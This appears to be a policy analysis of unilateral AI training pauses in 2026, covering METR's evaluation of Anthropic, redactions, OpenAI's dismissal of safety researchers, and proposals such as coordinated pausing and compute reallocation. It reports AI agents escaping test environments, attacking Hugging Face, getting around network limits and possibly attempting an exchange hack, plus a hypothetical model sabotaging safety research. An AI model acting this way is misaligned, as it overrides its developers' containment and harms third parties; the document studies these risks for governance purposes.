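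METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase by October. By that estimate, if the pace had doubled, Anthropic would have been progressing at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

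In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The estimate is compatible with AI only doubling the pace of progress, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for a training run.

### Why Anthropic redacted the evidence

Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind METR's main conclusions, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It left the conclusions themselves unchanged. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on that information.

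Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is now its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. He said Anthropic withheld the details because they were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

This reason for redacting is convincing for some of the evidence. A rival that learned which step was holding Anthropic back, and how Anthropic got past it, might save months of trial and error, so a company that wants the industry to slow down has good reason not to publish that information. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing evidence would have helped a competitor.

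The argument is weaker when the person asking is not a competitor. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White called the difficulty of verifying METR's work "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

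Parliamentary committees can take evidence in private, though Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks. It could instead let a second evaluator, or a government body with suitable security, examine the missing evidence and publish only whether it agreed with METR, which would reveal nothing new to competitors. At present the public has to rely on METR's judgment alone, and METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

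### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) describes the open letter they published a week later, addressed to OpenAI's safety committees and others, in which they denied mishandling sensitive information.

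ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not describe what the researchers had shared.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above the company's short-term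 interests.

The public evidence does not show who is right. Korbak may have had permission to talk to METR but told it something he should not have. OpenAI may have applied an unclear rule harshly, or used it as a pretext. A company that gives evaluators access needs to enforce confidentiality, or it would have to share less.

Either way, the dismissals may discourage other employees. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors. Employees who are unsure what the rules allow will probably tell evaluators as little as possible, even if the evaluators are entitled to know more.

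That could be a serious loss, because METR has found problems at OpenAI. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and the research organisation Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, though METR has not verified this. An evaluator would find such flaws much more slowly if the staff who run the system were afraid to explain it.

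### What a firm promise would need

None of the five channels obliges a developer to give a competitor a useful safety finding. A company that wanted to make such a promise would have to settle several points in advance:

- **Which findings it covers.** "Safety research" is too vague. The promise could cover any jailbreak that probably works on other companies' models, any training mistake that made a model deceptive, and any safeguard that greatly reduced a serious risk. It should apply even if competitors share nothing in return.
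- **Who receives them.** Sharing only with members of the Frontier Model Forum would leave out several developers with weak safeguards. Sharing with everyone would make leaks more likely, so the company might publish its safeguards but send descriptions of attacks only to developers that can protect them.
- **When it must share.** A fixed deadline, such as 30 days, would stop a company from waiting until a finding had lost its commercial value. It could allow extra time to fix a vulnerability, but not an unlimited amount.
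- **Who decides what to leave out.** If the company has the last word, it can redact whatever is embarrassing. An outside reviewer could see the full finding and overrule redactions that did not protect a genuine secret.
- **What employees may say.** Staff need written rules on what they can tell evaluators, and someone to ask in doubtful cases. They should not lose their jobs for following the answer.
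- **What happens if it fails to share.** An evaluator with access to the company's records could publish a list of missed deadlines without describing the findings themselves.

The hardest findings to decide whether to share are those that make models both safer and more capable. A company could often share the test for a problem while keeping its solution private. For example, if it discovered that a common training method taught models to hide their mistakes, it could give competitors the test that revealed this. They could then check their own models for the problem, but would still have to find a way to fix it.

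## The training pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, leading developers paused some of their training several times without a promise that their rivals would do the same. OpenAI did so in July and September, after AI agents escaped the environments meant to contain them. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training over the summer, after incidents involving its own models. In November it announced that it had also delayed its next model, although no incident had forced it to. These pauses were short, but they offer some of the first real evidence of what a company loses by acting alone. The table compares OpenAI's two pauses with Anthropic's November delay.

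| | OpenAI, July | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Agents attacked Hugging Face | An agent in training got around network limits | Anthropic wanted better security and alignment before training its next model |
| **What stopped** | Reinforcement learning for its newest models, and its largest planned run | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Pretraining of its next model |
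| **What went on** | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Work on less capable models | Sale of its current models, and any other training |
| **Condition for resuming** | Tighter research environments | A confirmed fix and further attack tests | Satisfactory progress on safety and security |
| **Length** | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | About six days | At least six weeks, and still under way in early December |

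### OpenAI's pause in July

In July, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased model, escaped from a test of their abilities and reached the open internet. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), the models targeted Hugging Face because it might have models and data that would help them complete the test. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents got out and hundreds joined the attack. OpenAI discovered them on 20 July and moved to shut them down.

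OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Agents often act for long periods without supervision at this stage, so it is an obvious place to look for another escape. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models OpenAI was preparing for use. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold when the company announced this on 18 August.

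Kahn dates the two-week pause to late July, so it had probably ended before the public heard of it. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) says that OpenAI did not answer questions about when the slowdown began.

No written commitment seems to have required this pause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases its promise to halt development on what a model can do, but the trigger in July was an attack that had already happened.

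The framework did become relevant in August, when OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (Li, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept measuring Astra's abilities but stopped internal work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements. This restriction is the closest any developer came in 2026 to pausing because its own framework required it. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the restriction.

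Altman wrote on 18 August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". That sounds like a fallback commitment, and OpenAI had just acted unilaterally. But Altman did not say what would make OpenAI do so again, or how it would act.

### The second pause in September

OpenAI acted again within five weeks. On 20 September, an agent training on an information-search task got around the limits on its network access and sent queries to a public chatbot. The incident was much smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, but it was the first escape OpenAI had disclosed since improving its security in August. Kahn concludes that those improvements were not enough.

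Kahn also reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

OpenAI first stopped only the training run in which the escape happened. By 25 September, it had widened the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The September pause was broader than the one in July, when evaluations continued.

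OpenAI's pause also had a better exit condition than a fixed period of two weeks, which can run out before anyone has solved the problem. OpenAI promised to wait until it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and had done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. However, OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met this condition.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练* by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. It had announced the wider pause six days earlier. The public learned of the restart on 23 October, when OpenAI said it had tightened its security and barred internet access during the training of frontier models (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). Outsiders therefore had no chance to object before training resumed. METR and Redwood Research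 had reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems the day before that announcement, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too soon.

No published promise appears to have required this pause either. But OpenAI explained that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Once the first assumption failed, OpenAI no longer had a good argument that the training was safe. It acted as though it were already following the rule it proposed that month, which would require developers to have a safety case to continue a frontier training run.

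A commitment based on this episode would be fairly easy to check. The company would publish the main assumptions in its safety case and promise to stop if one of them proved false. An outside evaluator could often tell whether an agent had reached the internet, but agreeing on whether a model has become too dangerous is much harder.

### What Anthropic delayed

Amodei's essay of 30 November produced contradictory headlines. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported a delay to training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in releases. Both were right, because Amodei described three separate delays:

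- **Pretraining.** Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data.
- **General release.** Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, and pushed back some launches, until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse.
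- **Internal use.** Anthropic limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

Only the delay to pretraining has a stated length, six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passages on release and internal use but applies the six weeks to the release of the latest model. Amodei did not say how long releases would be paused, and it is unclear whether that pause has ended.

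Holding back a finished model costs a company sales immediately, but starting pretraining late costs it nothing until the new model would have been ready, which may be many months later.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage from the essay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic could extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January.

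Anthropic has not published the standard it wants to reach. If it begins pretraining in January, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it met the standard first.

The delay was also quite new when Amodei announced it. If it lasts exactly six weeks and ends in January, Anthropic had planned to start no earlier than 20 November, at most ten days before the essay. A longer delay could have begun earlier in November.

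No written commitment seems to have required Anthropic's delay, as with OpenAI's pauses. The delays promised in Appendix A of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy probably did not apply, since Anthropic had no clear lead and could not vouch for its competitors. The one unconditional promise in the essay did not apply either. Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic delayed its model while he still held that belief, so the delay does not show whether the company would keep that promise.

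### Staff moves and the 14-day wait

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff in recent months to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They came mainly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and their new assignments have no end date. Anthropic was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

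These moves may slow Anthropic down more than the six-week delay. A training run can start as soon as the delay ends, but researchers who have moved indefinitely will not be there to improve it. The moves are also hard to fake, because hundreds of colleagues would notice if nobody had changed jobs.

As a third measure, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The wait gives testers some time to find faults in a model before it helps build its successor. As described, the wait does not prevent Anthropic from selling the model or using it for safety research.

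Amodei proposed that legislation require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. This would slow a developer much less than a pause in training. Suppose a developer trains three such models a year, and each makes its research 20 percent faster than the model before. During each wait, the developer would continue its research with the older model, so it would lose only the extra 20 percent in speed.

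| Wait after each model | Days of waiting per year | Research lost, in days at the older model's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 42 | About 8 |
| 60 days | 180 | 36 |
| 90 days | 270 | 54 |

On these made-up numbers, one company could probably manage the 14-day wait by itself, but might hesitate to lose 54 days of research if its rivals lost none. The loss also grows as models become more useful. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 42 days a year even with the 14-day wait.

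So the trial can show whether a wait is practical, for example whether staff find ways around it and whether testers discover anything useful in two weeks. It will show much less about whether a company could sustain the longer wait alone.

### Doubts about Anthropic's delay

Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, it would have lost little or nothing by delaying the next pretraining run.

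Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that an insider would probably expose the company if it were using such a public statement as cover. That is a fair point about an outright lie, but if the delay were real and also convenient for the company, employees might see nothing to expose.

Evaluators could tell how much the delay slowed Anthropic's work if they knew what the company's computers were doing during the six weeks. If Anthropic used them to train other models, the delay changed the order of its work more than the pace. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check during the autumn study.

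RogerDearnaley, also commenting on the post, defended the company. He pointed to the staff moves and the work on security as further sacrifices. He thought it rational for Anthropic to ask everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone unless it considered disaster inevitable. He guessed that Anthropic now felt able to slow down because it was less worried about Chinese companies catching up, since American developers had made their models harder to copy. If he is right, Anthropic accepted the delay when it felt fairly secure, and would be less likely to do so again under pressure.

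Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that even the safety practices Anthropic wants other companies to copy are "woefully inadequate". He also points out that Anthropic does not have to lead the industry to set an example. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front.

That concession weakens the case against pausing. If a company in second place can still influence its rivals, it has less to lose from a pause that lets a rival take the lead.

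Anthropic was already under pressure from former allies. Nolan writes that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Shortly before its stock market debut on 19 November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Amodei did not mention protests as a reason for the delay, but such criticism may make a company more willing to pause.

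### Employees' fears about unreleased models

On 24 November, six days before Amodei's essay, Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. It reported that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests.

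Some of the employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The employees may be wrong, and a news report of their fears is weaker evidence than a published test, but OpenAI's incidents support Anthropic's point about internal models. The September escape happened during training, and one of the two models in the July attack was unreleased, so a promise covering only public releases would not have prevented either incident. Such a promise might make matters worse if a company that cannot sell its best model uses it to build the next one.

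Pauses in training and limits on internal use address this risk more directly. Of the steps Anthropic announced in November, the limit on staff use of a frontier model is therefore among the most relevant to the employees' fears, although it received much less attention than the six-week pause.

### What the pauses cost

Amodei called Anthropic's delays to release and internal use "costly", and Lotz writes that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantages of slowing down. There is little public evidence of actual losses.

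Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened on 30 November, after Amodei published his essay. The share price is the clearest available measure of how investors judged the delay, and it should have fallen if they had expected serious damage.

But the rise does not show that pausing is free, let alone profitable. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and an opening price may not last. The same essay also proposed a law that could slow Anthropic's rivals. Over the previous weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts doubted them. Investors may have been reacting to the proposed law or the rumours, or they may have thought a careful company was less likely to suffer an expensive accident.

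The rise also makes the delay weaker evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, since it did not appear to hurt the company's shareholders that morning.

OpenAI has no public share price, but it did not obviously fall behind its competitors. It released Astra between its two pauses, and in November its public models were still about as good as Anthropic's, even though it also decided against releasing another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. That model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI might have been clearly ahead without the pauses, but nobody can check this.

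There is little sign that customers have left, and a short pause gives them little reason to. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's current models remain available during the delay. A business that uses Claude to write software would notice a difference only if a competitor released its next model well before Anthropic did.

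Rivals did not visibly rush to take advantage, partly because they had problems of their own. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic disclosed its own slowdown at the end of August. After three incidents involving its models, it had halted outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. Some of that training was still on hold. Anthropic had previously argued that a developer that followed its safeguards would not immediately need to pause.

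During its summer slowdown, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security targets before it could resume its previous work.

OpenAI's closest competitor was therefore slowing down at roughly the same time. Google also restricted its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training. Both companies seem to have acted because of their own safety problems rather than OpenAI's example, but their caution probably reduced the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's pauses.

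Rivals could not copy or exploit OpenAI's July pause while it was secret. A company that wants its pause to influence others has to announce it early, but competitors then also learn when they can exploit it.

Anthropic's November delay is a better test of whether competitors will follow, because Amodei announced it while it was under way. Johnson thinks he meant it to nudge other frontier companies towards a larger halt. Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay proposing shared safety standards and changing limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. These were proposals for everyone, and Lotz does not report any new pause by OpenAI. A few days is too short to conclude that no competitor will follow.

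### Why a long pause would be different

Amodei called six weeks substantial because, he said, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. A company three months ahead of its American rivals would lose half that lead by pausing for six weeks. If it paused for a year, it would lose all of it, and probably its lead over Chinese developers too.

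The losses may also start suddenly. Suppose two equally good companies each release a better model every four months, and customers begin to leave a company once its best model is two generations behind. If one company pauses for six weeks, its next model arrives six weeks late, so it is one generation behind for six weeks and loses no customers.

If the same company pauses for a year, its rival gets two generations ahead in the eighth month, and customers start to leave. By the time the company releases its next model, 16 months after the pause began, its rival has released four. The company is still three generations behind, and customers keep leaving even though the pause is over.

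The six-week pause cost nothing, but a year-long pause would cost a great deal, so the short pause is poor evidence about a longer one. Real customers do not all leave at the same moment, but a delay can still be harmless up to a certain length and very expensive beyond it.

Staff and investors would also accept a short pause more readily than a long or open-ended one. Many researchers would be glad to spend six weeks fixing security, but in a two-year pause some would take jobs where they could train models. Investors who accept a delay until January might sell their shares if the company could not give a restart date.

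Companies also choose when to pause, and they are more likely to do so when they have little to lose. The companies that paused were all leading developers with popular products already on sale. A smaller developer that depended on its next model to raise money could lose far more in the same six weeks.

The benefits of a long pause may also be greater than short pauses suggest. Two weeks was enough time for OpenAI to add monitoring in the summer, but not to close every gap, as the September escape showed. A long pause might allow researchers to solve problems that they can only patch in a few weeks. Each month of a long pause could cost more than a month of a short one, but it could also be more valuable.

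Anthropic may face a harder test in January. If it is still unhappy with its security by then, and a rival has just released a much better model, another delay would hurt it more than the first six weeks did. So far, no developer has publicly extended a pause while a competitor was pulling ahead.

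## Outside proposals for a developer acting alone

Several outsiders have written plans for a developer whose rivals keep going when it stops. A hypothetical case helps compare them. A developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival when it finds signs of serious misalignment in its newest model, such as the model quietly sabotaging safety research. It tells the government, which declines to act.

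### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a dangerous discovery at one company should stop work at all of them. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work too.
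4. Developers analyse the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. They resume only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

The scheme comes in four versions. The first is entirely voluntary and relies on public pressure. In the second, developers agree beforehand on the conditions for pausing. In the third, one auditor tests several developers' models, and the developers all agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

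If the scheme works, a careful developer does not fall behind by stopping, because everyone else stops too. In the example, the government has refused to act, which rules out the fourth version. The second and third would work only if the companies had signed up before the discovery, since a rival three months behind has little reason to sign afterwards. That leaves public pressure, and the rival could respond that its own model has shown no such problem. This excuse is more plausible when the problem is misalignment than when it is weapons knowledge, because two equally capable models can behave very differently.

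Alaga and Schuett saw antitrust law as a major obstacle, and the September 2026 lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI down suggests they were right to worry. The 2026 pauses fell well short of the third step, since no rival is known to have paused in response to any of them.

### When to leave the race

Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) is a plan for an imaginary company, Magma, whose only aim is to prevent a takeover by AI systems or by people who control them. Magma is within a few months of the frontier, expects AI to be able to automate AI research within three years, and does not know how hard it will be to make AI safe.

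Clymer wants Magma to build more capable models at nearly full speed until AI makes research on AI software about three times as fast. Until then, safety work should slow Magma by no more than about 5 percent. He thinks models at this stage pose little extreme risk, and that other companies would not slow down if Magma did. He wants Magma's safety staff to mostly prepare for later by warning people, working on extreme security and getting ready to use AI for safety research. If AI made safety research ten times as fast for eight months, researchers would make more than six years' worth of progress.

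After that stage, Clymer sees three possible outcomes. The best is a pause of more than about four months that competitors join. Failing that, Magma could continue until AI systems take over its research, provided they are at least as trustworthy and capable as the people they replace. The third outcome, which Clymer calls "self-destruction", is that Magma slows down alone and lets others overtake it.

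If no joint pause is likely, whether Magma should stay in the race depends mainly on its position. A company among the leaders should usually stay, because it can keep doing relevant safety research, acquire more computing power, and still drop out later. A company that is falling decisively behind should consider leaving. If it is six months behind when a reckless leader removes humans from AI research, it may have only a few months left to influence what happens. It should then move its staff and computers to safety work and lobby hard for government intervention. Dropping out would make its lobbying more credible, because officials could no longer suspect it of trying to slow the leader to catch up. Clymer holds this part of the plan only weakly.

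OpenAI's Charter also calls for a company that is behind to stop competing, but only if the leader is careful, whereas the company in Clymer's proposal would leave partly because the leader may be reckless.

One reader of Clymer's post doubted that a company behind the leader would have any influence. The reader guessed there was a 15 percent chance that the other important developers would listen if OpenAI, then in the lead, shut down and explained that it had found something it could not contain. The reader thought they would ignore Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek. Another reader replied that a company leaving the race should spend everything it has left on safety research and lobbying rather than simply close. That answers much of the first objection, since the research could be useful even if no other company stopped.

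Clymer's first stage may already be over, at least at Anthropic. He guessed that tripling the speed of software research would multiply the overall pace of AI progress by about 1.5. METR's autumn estimates imply that AI alone was multiplying Anthropic's pace of improvement by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2), though only on well-specified tasks. If those estimates are roughly right, a company at that point could no longer cite Clymer's plan as a reason to continue at nearly full speed.

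### Plans for different amounts of political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, orders four plans by how much other people are willing to do, from the most political will to the least. Plan A needs a strong international agreement to slow down. Plan B needs a US government that makes gaining time a priority. Plan C applies when there is little government help but the leading company is willing to use much of its lead for safety. Plan D applies when the company's leaders are unwilling to do this and only a small group of employees takes the danger seriously.

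In the example, the government's refusal rules out Plans A and B, so the outcome depends on the company's leaders. If they will not give up the lead, the employees who found the problem have to do what they can with the staff and computing power they are given. *Ten people on the inside*, a related post based partly on conversations with Greenblatt, describes a standard of caution that would make the total risk minimal if every developer met it, but predicts that competition will probably stop them from doing so.

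Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group known for its forecasts. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, monitor each other's computer chips and share research, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the alternatives that the scenario describes more briefly. Plan B is to sabotage Chinese efforts to gain time, Plan C is to "burn the lead", Plan D is to race, and Plan S is to shut everything down.

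*AI 2040* mostly advises governments. Marius Hobbhahn first thought that it needed too many unlikely things to go right, but then decided that this was because the problem is hard and that the plan was still the best available. His defence doesn't help a developer whose government has already declined to cooperate. For that developer, the scenario is mainly useful as a warning about how little a company can do alone.

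Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the offer of a deal is serious. If China is determined to race regardless, he thinks development should resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

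A developer could adopt another of the group's proposals without anyone's permission. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that companies publish audited figures on how they use their computing power, then move much of it away from making models more capable. In their illustration, the share for capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent, while the share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, but say this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

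That estimate is for a policy covering the whole industry, and one company would achieve much less. But the company could recover part of the cost by selling the computing power it freed instead of leaving its machines idle. Outsiders could also use the audited figures to check whether a delay was real, which nobody outside Anthropic could do for its delay in November.

### MIRI's case for a halt

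The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, wants governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop AI development everywhere. It hopes this will lead to a worldwide halt, possibly lasting decades, until researchers are justifiably confident that they can continue without risking catastrophe.

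MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research describes four paths the world could take. The developer in the example is on the one it calls "Light-Touch", where governments mostly leave AI companies to act as they see fit. MIRI proposes that governments agree to change paths. According to openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon, who leads MIRI, told Canadian parliamentarians that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet, so countries should first build the ability to stop.

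MIRI's view of the danger still implies fairly clearly that a company should stop. Nate Soares of MIRI, in a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion about reaching superintelligence with anything like modern methods would be to "back off". Having stopped, a developer that believed him would not restart even if a rival caught up. It would gain very little unless others also stopped, though it would avoid being the company that caused the disaster and might give governments a reason to act.

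*AI 2040* takes the idea of a full shutdown seriously, and one co-author wrote that a shutdown "might even be better than Plan A". The paper does not recommend one because it expects a shutdown agreement to be hard to win and likely to break down, after which the race would resume. Soares thinks Plan A would probably fail as written but might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut AI development down.

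One reader of *AI 2040* wanted to go further and restrict the spread of AI research, arguing that someone may discover a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. A single company could do part of this by keeping its own capability discoveries secret. One of the paper's authors replied that limiting what researchers may tell each other would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. A developer could partly address both concerns by publishing its evidence of misalignment but not the methods that made the model so capable.

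### What three months can buy

Plan C depends on how much safety a company gains for each month of lead it gives up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) is one of the few attempts to estimate this. Its model covers an 18-month period that starts with AI able to automate all software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. Its main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI if a company goes through this period at full speed.

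In Gan's scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger from its models every 2.9 months. Three months would therefore cut it by slightly more than half. If the company did this at the start of the period, and the knowledge stayed useful for later models, its chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 49 percent. (A 75 percent chance corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. Multiplying that by 0.488 gives 0.676, and 1 − e^(−0.676) is about 0.49.)

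The company would also fall behind by less than it might fear. Computing power in the scenario doubles every six months, so after three months the company has about 41 percent more. It could then follow its original development schedule, three months late, with 35 percent of its computing power instead of 50. The 15 percent this frees could also go to safety.

But three months is far too short to make the models safe by Gan's standard, a risk of roughly 1 percent a month. Meeting that standard at the most dangerous point would mean cutting the danger by a factor of about 57, which would take at least 17.2 months even with all computing power devoted to safety. A year's delay achieves much more than a few months, because each halving of the danger builds on the last and more computing power becomes available for safety as the total grows. Even if safety research is somewhat less productive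 than in the main scenario, a rule that uses a full year of delay lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it were half as productive as Gan assumes, three months would reduce the danger by only 30 percent.

Gan's model does not include rivals, but they matter a great deal to a company acting alone. The table therefore adds a hypothetical rival that starts the same period three months later, would face the same 75 percent risk at full speed, and can cause a catastrophe independently of the leader.

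| What the leader does | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 94% |
| Spends three months on safety and keeps the results | 87% |
| Leaves the race and shares nothing | 75% |
| Spends three months on safety, and the rival uses the results | 74% |
| Does the same, then leaves the race | 49% |

The inputs are guesses, so the ranking matters more than the percentages. A leader that keeps its safety research to itself gains little from its three months, because the rival is as dangerous as before. Sharing the research does about as much good as leaving the race, as in the earlier five-developer example.

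The last row may overstate the case for leaving. Clymer argues that a leading company should stay because it can continue producing safety research for years, and because a safe and very capable AI could help defend the world against dangerous ones. The table leaves out both benefits. It also assumes that the rival uses what it receives, which a reckless rival might not do.

The lead may also last longer than three months. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but estimates that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Presumably a follower moves more slowly once it has nobody to copy. If the same ratio applies to companies, a rival three months behind might need between four and a half and nine months to catch up. The effect is probably smaller between two American companies, which copy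 less from each other and have similar resources.

### Whether a leader gains by waiting

A company can have a selfish reason to give up some of its lead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that care only about profit. Each chooses how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

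Both firms race when the risk is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either outcome is possible in between. Under restraint, the leader advances a certain distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Once the firms are equally advanced, both pause, unless they are already so far beyond what is safe that they prefer to keep racing.

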